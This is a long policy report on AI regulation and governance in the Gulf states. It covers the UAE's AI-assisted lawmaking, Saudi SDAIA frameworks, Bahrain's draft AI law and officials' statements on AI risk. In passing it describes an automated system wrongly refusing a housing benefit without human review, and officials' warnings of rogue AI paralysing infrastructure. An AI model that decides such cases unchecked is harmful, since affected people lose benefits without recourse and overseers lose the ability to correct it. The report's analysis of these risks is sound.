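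1. The system links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services.
2. It tracks how laws affect people and the economy, and proposes changes where a law seems out of date.
3. It helps officials draft the new text.
4. It collects comments from those with a stake in the proposal and suggests improvements.
5. Officials decide what to accept, and the bill then follows the usual constitutional route.

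A federal bill normally goes from the cabinet to the Federal National Council, a half-elected chamber that can recommend changes but cannot block it, and then to the president and the rulers of the seven emirates. Many recent federal laws, including the data protection law, are decree-laws, which the president can issue with the cabinet and without the council's prior review. Fewer people outside the government read a decree-law before it takes effect, so the officials who check the system's draft matter more.

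Al-Hammadi said developers had built in principles that the government would not compromise on. For example, a person must remain accountable for the result, and the system must work transparently, protect private data, respect the constitution and draw on a sound knowledge of existing law. She said that for now "AI can advise" but the human is in command. The UAE wants a version it can share with other countries within two years.

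These limits determine who signs a law, but they don't guarantee that the signer has read it closely. Al-Hammadi told the same audience that the UAE had changed 90% of its laws in four years. At that pace, officials will be tempted to accept a draft that looks complete. For example, if the system drafted an amendment allowing departments to verify incomes automatically but left out a right to human review, someone would have to notice the missing clause, which is usually harder than correcting a badly written one.

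Bahrain's Shura Council, the appointed upper house of its legislature, also introduced a range of AI and digital projects in 2025 to simplify its procedures, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Continuous digital transformation and AI innovation at the Shura Council of Bahrain* (2026). These tools help the members who examine bills, while the UAE's system mainly helps the government that proposes them.

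### The AI system in the UAE cabinet

The government announced a separate project, the National AI System, in June 2025. From January 2026, the system was to be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Its tasks are to analyse their decisions in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*.

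The title "member" overstates the system's role, since an adviser has no vote and ministers remain responsible for their decisions. The system could still influence them, because its instant analysis may arrive before anyone has formed a view. The announcement did not explain who built the system, which data it uses or how a minister could dispute its advice.

There is little public evidence of the National AI System's use. By June 2026 the government had created a Ministerial Council for AI and Development. A state news agency report carried by Al Bayan linked the council to the use of AI in services, decision-making and policy, but gave no example of a decision that the system had changed. The system may be useful in private, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether ministers take its advice seriously or treat it mostly as a symbol.

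### Saudi Arabia's principles and draft law

Saudi Arabia launched its National Strategy for Data and AI in October 2020. Its targets for 2030 included 20,000 data and AI specialists, 300 start-ups and 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of investment. SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah in September 2026 that government spending on AI rose by about 56% between 2023 and 2024.

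Alghamdi said that month that more than 1.2 million people had taken part in a programme to train a million Saudis in AI, according to Al Eqtisadiah. A day later the newspaper attributed a figure of just over 120,000 trainees to Al-Shahrani. One figure may be a mistake, or the two men may have been counting different things, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the government had met its target.

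SDAIA began work on its ethics principles in 2021 and issued them in 2022. There are seven:

- integrity and fairness
- privacy and security
- humanity
- social and environmental benefits
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and responsibility

The principles come with a scale of risk, and SDAIA expects more checks on systems that could affect people's basic rights. Registration under the scheme is optional. In 2024 SDAIA added separate guidelines for government employees and the public on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Both sets advise users to keep confidential information out of these tools and to check the results.

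SDAIA's newest document, the risk management framework of July 2026, gives government bodies and companies a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks (Arab News, *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). It was released as companies were making more use of autonomous systems (Elshaeri, *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, 2026). Abdulrahman Al-Habib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, counts it among more than 12 tools the kingdom has developed to regulate AI and encourage responsible use (Al Eqtisadiah, *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026).

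In the housing case, a department that followed the framework would have listed wrongful refusals as a risk before switching the system on, and estimated how likely and how harmful they were. It might then have required an official to confirm every refusal, and monitored the error rate afterwards. This is good practice and could well have prevented the mistake, but the framework sets no fine for departments that ignore it.

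The Personal Data Protection Law gives the woman more options, because it applies to public bodies as well as companies. She can ask for the data the department holds about her, have the income record corrected and complain to SDAIA. She can also seek compensation in court if a breach of the law harmed her. Correcting the record would not by itself reverse the refusal. For that, she would probably have to go to the Board of Grievances, the kingdom's administrative court. Her complaint could also be awkward for SDAIA if the wrong record came from a database that its own National Information Center runs.

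The best-known Saudi draft law on AI is the Global AI Hub Law, which the communications commission that Alswaha chairs published for consultation in April 2025. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under the laws of another country, an arrangement often called a "data embassy". The draft is mainly a way to attract customers for the kingdom's computing capacity, and it sets no general duties for people who build or use AI.

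In August 2026 the Saudi cabinet approved the statute of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The statute gives research on ethics a firmer legal basis. Alghamdi said SDAIA was working closely with the centre. ICAIRE can study problems such as unfair benefit decisions and train officials to avoid them, but it is not a regulator and the woman could not appeal to it.

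### Bahrain's attempt at an AI law

Bahrain has come closest to a general AI law. In April 2024 its Shura Council endorsed a 38-article proposal by five of its members, among them Ali Al-Shehabi and Dalal Al-Zayed. One member, Bassam Albinmohamed, voted against it, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse*. In endorsing the proposal, the council only asked the government to draft a bill and send it to Parliament within six months, though some reports called the result a new law.

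The proposal included a fine of up to 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) for using AI to make decisions that need human intervention or assessment (Mariya, 2024, *Individuals exploiting AI technologies may face imprisonment and fines*). The maximum was 2,000 dinars for programming or introducing AI in ways that violate personal liberty or private life. The first fine fits the housing case better than any other AI-specific text in the Gulf, but it would punish whoever misused the system, and the woman would still need another way to get her benefit.

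The government told Parliament in a letter that existing laws already covered many of the bill's aims, according to Darwish in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives*. It wanted more research into AI's effects on ethics, security and individual rights, and suggested a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new technology under official supervision. The bill would also have created a new authority, which the government may have seen as a rival to its existing agencies.

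In July 2026 Al-Zayed told the Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad that the bill contained a chapter of sanctions, ranging from warnings and rising administrative fines to the withdrawal of licences and criminal penalties. Legislators were still debating the bill in October, when Gulf Daily News' *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026) reported a call from within the Shura Council for a flexible framework that would protect people without holding back innovation.

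Some of the same members also proposed a narrower measure, an addition to the 2014 cybercrime law that would punish people who fake audio or video to damage someone's reputation or for another unlawful purpose. Offenders would face prison, a fine of 3,000 to 10,000 dinars, or both, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Moves to Criminalize AI Misuse in Deepfake and Defamation Cases*. Such a change is easier to pass because police and courts already know how to apply the law it amends.

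Bahrain's other AI documents are mostly for officials. The Information and eGovernment Authority's 2025 general policy sets principles for the government's use of AI and allocates responsibilities (Radhi, Alali and colleagues 2026, in *Corporate Governance 2026*). The authority plans to train public employees in areas such as health and education, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain launches national AI policy*. The Gulf Cooperation Council's ethics manual adds regional principles, including human dignity and respect for Islamic values and national identity.

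Bahrain's 2018 personal data law allows people to object to a decision based solely on automated assessment of matters such as their finances, and to ask for a different method. For now, this is the best argument in Bahrain for someone challenging a department's automated refusal. The department could answer that the decision was not solely automated because an official approved it, even if that official only clicked a button.

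### Qatar, Oman and Kuwait

The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, drafted Qatar's AI strategy, and the communications ministry adopted it in 2019. Its six pillars are education, data access, employment, business, research and ethics. The ministry followed the strategy in September 2025 with a National AI Policy Brief on ethical and coordinated use of AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar’s Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation*. The Shura Council, Qatar's legislature, had discussed how to adapt foreign models to the country, but nobody had yet proposed a draft AI law.

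In September 2024, Qatar's central bank issued AI rules for the firms it licenses, so banks there have stricter obligations. A customer wrongly refused a loan could cite rules that the bank's regulator enforces. The housing applicant would have to rely on the 2016 personal data law or go to the administrative courts. The law lets her ask for corrections, but it allows the state exemptions for purposes that include its economic and financial interests.

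Oman approved a National Programme for AI and Advanced Digital Technologies in 2024 and later issued a policy on the safe and ethical use of AI. The programme promotes the use of AI in the economy and the development of local technology. Under the policy, organisations should keep their systems fair, transparent and under human oversight. Neither document sets its own penalties. Oman's 2022 data law does, but it exempts public bodies performing their legal duties, which probably include paying benefits. Someone refused a benefit would have to challenge the refusal itself in an administrative court.

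Kuwait's Central Agency for Information Technology has drafted a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2028. The privacy rules of CITRA, the telecommunications regulator, bind the service providers it oversees, so they might cover a company that hosted the department's data but probably not the department itself. As in Oman, the woman's most realistic option would be an ordinary appeal against an administrative decision, with the use of AI as one of the facts of the case.

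### Flexible rules or enforceable ones

Supporters of flexible rules argue that legislators cannot predict how AI will develop. A detailed law may ban something harmless, miss something dangerous and take years to amend, whereas an agency can rewrite a guideline in weeks. At the Davos panel where Al-Hammadi spoke, Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, said regulators should deal with problems as they arise. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that Europe's attention to possible harms had made it less competitive. Small states that want foreign AI companies to invest have a reason to consider these arguments.

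Waiting for problems works only if someone finds out about them and has to fix them. Someone who is refused a benefit by an AI system may never learn that software was involved. If she does, she can cite the ethics principles, but no one is required to respond. This weakness is greatest when the government uses the AI, because data protection laws in the UAE and Oman largely exempt public bodies, and government departments have little commercial reason to worry about their reputations.

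Gulf governments can write strict digital rules when they want to. The UAE has set a minimum age of 15 for social media, with extra protection for users aged 15 to 16. According to Al Bayan, the rules make platforms responsible for checking ages, reducing risks and limiting commercial targeting of children. The government gave companies these definite duties even though social media, like AI, changes quickly.

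A short statute could do the same for automated decisions. It could require any public body to tell people when AI was used in deciding their case, give reasons for a refusal and, on request, have the decision reviewed by an official who can change it. Agencies such as SDAIA could keep the technical standards in guidelines and update them as systems improve. Bahrain's sandbox could fit this arrangement as long as people whose applications go through a system on trial keep the same right to a review as everyone else.

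## What the officials say about AI risk and international rules

Omar Al Olama has probably argued for flexible AI rules more often in public than any other Gulf official. He says that a society that blocks a new technology falls behind, that officials have to understand AI before they regulate it, and that no country can manage AI alone because it crosses borders. Each claim has some merit, but he sometimes draws stronger conclusions from them than they support.

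### The printing press argument

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Al Olama compared strict AI regulation to the Ottoman Empire's treatment of the printing press. *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports his version of the story, in which three groups went to the sultan. Calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared fake copies of the Quran, and senior advisers wanted to ban the press and see what it did to other societies first. Al Olama said the Middle East then banned printing for 200 years, although everyone else had adopted it. He compared the first two fears to today's worries about jobs and misinformation. He would answer the calligraphers by retraining some workers, giving others better tools and letting older ones retire early.

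The history is only partly accurate. Muslims in the empire started printing late, in the 1720s, when Ibrahim Müteferrika opened a press in Istanbul with the sultan's permission. But Jewish printers were working in the city by the early 1500s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. The ban is doubtful. It is usually attributed to a decree of Selim I in 1515, but nobody has produced the text, and the historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the story came from European writers who repeated one another. If she is right, the delay may have had less to do with regulation than with readers who were content with manuscripts.

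Even if there was a real ban on printing, it would be weak evidence about the effects of ordinary regulation. European governments licensed printers and censored books for centuries, and printing spread anyway. The example is a good argument against banning a useful technology outright, which few governments want to do with AI, but it gives little reason to oppose making a company test a model before releasing it.

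Al Olama's comparison with the Ottomans is weakest for harms that nobody can undo. If the Ottomans did ban printing, they could lift the ban whenever they liked, and what they lost was mainly time. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital network could kill patients before any government had time to change its policy. For harms like that, the advisers' suggestion to wait and watch sounds more reasonable than it does in Al Olama's story. Its main flaw is that a country that waits is still exposed to attacks that start elsewhere.

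Al Olama has himself argued for acting before the harm is proven, as the sultan's advisers did. Seven weeks before the printing press speech, he warned of disaster if governments took too long to act, according to The National's *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (2023). Two months after the speech, he went further in his TIME essay, *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024). He called the potential for harm "colossal" and listed rogue AI paralysing critical infrastructure, deepfakes destroying trust in information, and cyber threats causing many deaths. He wrote that governments tightened nuclear safety guidelines after Chernobyl and standardised air traffic language after two jets collided at Tenerife, but that they cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting on AI.

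### Understanding AI before regulating it

In Davos in January 2024, Al Olama complained that some people dealing with AI were approaching it "with ignorance" and said officials needed to educate themselves first, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. This is sensible advice, because an official who does not know that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question might approve the model after one good demonstration.

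It works less well as a condition for writing any rules. Drug regulators approve medicines whose workings scientists only partly understand, because they can require trials and look at the results. AI regulators could likewise ask for test results. Al Olama has also described what happens when governments take too long to learn. In October 2024, he said that social media was already a problem in 2007 or 2008 and that governments were only then discussing solutions (Alomar, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*).

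He proposes moving faster by keeping the rules short. In the TIME essay he criticised laws that take effect years after they are written and suggested a simple set modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. He gave the example of an AI system that can treat only one of two critically ill patients. Under the first law, he wrote, the system would leave the choice to a person.

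The law does not really produce that answer, because the system breaks the rule against inaction whichever patient it leaves untreated. Al Olama has to add the handover to a person himself. The handover is a good idea, but a hospital would still need to know which other decisions to refer, how quickly a doctor must respond and who is liable for a mistake, and laws are long because they include such details.

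### AI across borders

The claim that AI crosses borders is the easiest of the three to defend, especially for a small country. The UAE uses many American models, and Al Olama's authority cannot inspect how a company in California trains them. In his 2024 essay, he urged other governments to agree on "universal basic laws for AI" that each could build its own legislation on.

A powerful enough country's rules can still affect companies abroad. American export controls led G42 to remove its Huawei equipment, even though no treaty required it. International rules also need national rules to implement them. Al Olama's argument therefore supports making both, and is a weak reason to delay national rules.

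On October 14, 2026, he applied the same reasoning to weapons, saying that the major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). Starting with the major powers makes sense because a treaty among small states would not limit American or Chinese arsenals. However, the UAE itself has been cautious about the issue. In November 2023, it and Saudi Arabia abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on the first resolution about autonomous weapons. The UAE also has an arms industry that makes drones.

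### From "out of hand" to no brakes

Al Olama's tone has changed several times since 2024. In October 2024, he told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that governments had no time to wait for AI "to get out of hand". Six months later, at Dubai AI Week, he promoted "frictionless AI" and wanted every new company in the country to be "AI-first". Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* reported that the UAE would concentrate on speeding up AI and stay out of the debate over regulation versus innovation.

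At the opening of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the UAE's AI minister warned that AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of economic and technological power. He called for stronger international institutions and independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI across borders (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*). He also wanted governments to prioritize access to technology and infrastructure (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

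A court is the most ambitious of these ideas. International courts generally need the consent of the states they judge, so an AI tribunal would need the agreement of the United States and China to have much effect. The UAE would also have to let outsiders judge companies such as G42, and it has limited an international court's power over it before. In May 2025 the International Court of Justice removed Sudan's case against the UAE under the Genocide Convention, because the UAE had opted out of the court's jurisdiction over such disputes when it joined the treaty.

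Al Olama set out red lines for AI at the Dreamforce conference in September 2026, Stan reported. He sounded much more relaxed in an interview with the business channel CNBC on October 8. According to Al Bayan's summary, he said the UAE would never call for brakes on AI or ask companies to stop. He also said the worldwide debate had become dangerously pessimistic and that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. He accepted that there were risks but dismissed scenarios of outright destruction.

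In the same interview, he objected to technology companies calling themselves "labs". He argued that the word makes them sound like non-profits working for the public, when they are businesses that want revenue. He wanted less discussion of whether the technology is dangerous and more of how to hold the companies responsible. Six days later, he said AI must earn trust through accountability and through oversight matched to the risk before it gains broader powers to make decisions (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*).

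### Whether his statements fit together

Most of these statements are compatible. Someone can oppose a halt to AI development and still want companies to pay for the damage they cause, as most people do with cars. Al Olama has consistently wanted early rules that do not stop anyone from building. His "labs" remark is also fair, since a company's name should not affect its liability.

His views on the size of the danger are harder to reconcile. In his 2024 essay he wrote that a disaster could exceed anything the world had seen, but he later said on CNBC that the fears were overblown. He may have changed his mind, though it would be odd to become less worried as AI systems became far more capable. The difference in audience probably explains some of the contrast. People at a UN meeting expect warnings, while a business channel's viewers include people the UAE wants as investors.

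The larger problem is that his government's schedule conflicts with his idea of trust. In Geneva he said the UAE planned to bring agentic AI into 50% of government operations within two years, according to Al Bayan. If AI has to earn trust before it gets more power, nobody can know that half of the government's operations will be ready for it by 2028. Officials with a target to meet will also find it hard to report that a system has failed its trial.

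Accountability for companies is also weak within the UAE, which still has no general AI law under which a regulator could penalise a developer for releasing an unsafe model. Al Olama, however, told CNBC that the UAE was unique in the world in having rules that keep AI under control without restricting it.

### Alghamdi on decisions without oversight

At a press briefing in Riyadh on September 14, 2026, SDAIA president Abdullah Alghamdi warned that faster innovation could lead to harm if people hand consequential decisions to AI systems without enough oversight. According to Al Eqtisadiah, he stressed that the aim was for governance to keep pace with innovation and preserve the human role, not to slow innovation down. He said SDAIA's seven principles should apply from a system's design through to its use.

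This risk is less dramatic than a rogue AI shutting down a power grid, but a Gulf agency can do more about it. SDAIA, for example, could immediately bar its own systems from refusing anyone a service without human review.

Alghamdi also mentioned the main difficulty with oversight, which is that AI systems can process so much information and decide so fast that people may struggle to keep up. An official cannot seriously check every decision of a system that makes thousands an hour. Oversight would then have to mean limiting what the system may decide alone, regularly checking samples of the decisions it does make, and giving someone the authority to switch it off.

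### Al Banai on slowing down

Alghamdi spoke just after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower and more tightly regulated AI development. Amodei warned that capabilities were starting to outpace the industry's ability to understand, test and control its systems, according to TradeArabia's *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI race, stronger regulation* (2026).

At the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi on October 6, Faisal Al Banai, the UAE president's adviser on strategic research, dismissed talk of slowing down as "blah, blah" and said everyone was going ahead at full steam, according to the Serbian newspaper Danas (Peljto, 2026, *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call, and President Trump had opposed it.

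Al Banai had sounded more careful in May 2025, when he said governments faced a "challenging dilemma" in trying to stay ahead in innovation while dealing with ethical concerns. *Governments urged to keep up with new tech* (Cabral, 2025) reports that he urged them to balance usefulness and oversight. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can supervise how people use AI without slowing its developers.

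Al Olama may well be right that nobody will slow down, and a company that paused alone would mostly lose customers to its rivals. But this is the usual reason for wanting an agreement, because each developer might accept a limit that also applied to the others. Al Olama uses that reasoning for autonomous weapons, but two days after Al Banai's speech he rejected it for AI development in general.

Both men also represent a country that has committed large sums to rapid growth. In a speech published by the UAE Embassy in Washington, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade and that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived for its AI campus. He also said "we are not slowing down". If AI development slowed worldwide, the UAE would have less use for its expensive data centres.

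### What the Gulf states signed at the AI summits

Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf states at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which accepts that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promises cooperation on the risks. Al Olama gave his printing press speech less than four weeks later.

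At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, both countries supported a ministers' statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. Two organisations from Abu Dhabi made a more specific promise. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were among 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which a developer:

1. decides what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and publishes the thresholds
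2. tests its models against those thresholds
3. does not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them

The last step is to stop, but this is voluntary and each company applies it to itself. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the research council that Al Banai leads, so when he made fun of slowing down, an institute under him had already agreed to stop in some circumstances. G42 published its framework in February 2025, and its first thresholds cover biological threats and offensive hacking. No Gulf regulator checks whether either organisation keeps its commitments.

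At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UAE signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Saudi Arabia was not among the initial signatories. The Paris statement covered catastrophic risk much less than the Bletchley Declaration did, so it placed few demands on a government that wanted to build quickly.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the UAE was mostly promoting the spread of AI. On a panel with an adviser to the Trump administration, the UAE's minister, Al Olama, said his country ranked first in a Microsoft report on AI use (Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026)). He also praised India's transparent and open-source approach as a model for the Global South (NDTV's *UAE Backs India's Transparent AI Push At Delhi Summit*).

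### The Gulf at the United Nations

Al Olama helped design the process he addressed in Geneva. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed him to a 39-member advisory body on AI, along with Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist and member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council. Members served in a personal capacity. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in 2025. One of the scientific panel's 40 members is from the UAE.

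The advisory body did not recommend an international AI agency with enforcement powers, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. Al Olama's judicial mechanisms therefore go beyond what he and his colleagues had proposed two years earlier. In Geneva he also asked governments to move from regulating technology to governing its effects, according to Al Bayan. Governing effects suits courts, which usually deal with harm after it has happened, but it is less useful against the disasters he had said nobody should wait for. The dialogue meets again in New York in 2027.

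The four smaller states have been less visible. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Qatar used the Geneva meeting to launch a Global Alliance for AI Ethics. Bahrain has done more on military AI. It endorsed the US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and in 2024 it began co-leading a working group with the United States on assurance, which means checking that military systems behave as intended.

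Officials in Oman and Kuwait talk mainly about adopting AI and training people to use it. They have said little publicly about catastrophic risks or treaties, but their governments have accepted some international principles. All six Gulf states belong to UNESCO, whose members adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It advises that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. This is clearer guidance on the two patients in Al Olama's example than anything in the Omani or Kuwaiti national strategies.

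### Riyadh's summits

Saudi Arabia has tried to make Riyadh a regular meeting place for AI policy. SDAIA held its GAIN summit in 2020, 2022 and 2024, the first online because of the pandemic. ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational and cultural organisation, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World at the 2024 summit. The charter is another set of principles that carries no penalties.

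In September 2026 the city hosted UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, after earlier forums in Czechia, Slovenia and Thailand. Alghamdi gave his warning about oversight at the opening briefing, alongside a UNESCO deputy director-general and the acting head of ICAIRE. Al Eqtisadiah reported that organisers had invited 124 countries and that about 60 ministers and heads of delegation joined a closed session on the first day. Around 16,500 people registered, compared with an early forecast of 1,200. The turnout shows that Saudi Arabia can bring governments together, though registering for the forum did not commit anyone to international rules.

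It is unclear whether the 2026 GAIN summit took place. SDAIA had announced it for September 15–17, during the UNESCO forum of September 14–17. But Alghamdi's briefing the day before GAIN was due to open was about the UNESCO forum, and GAIN does not appear in the newspaper's long account of the briefing. SDAIA may have postponed the summit or merged it with the forum.
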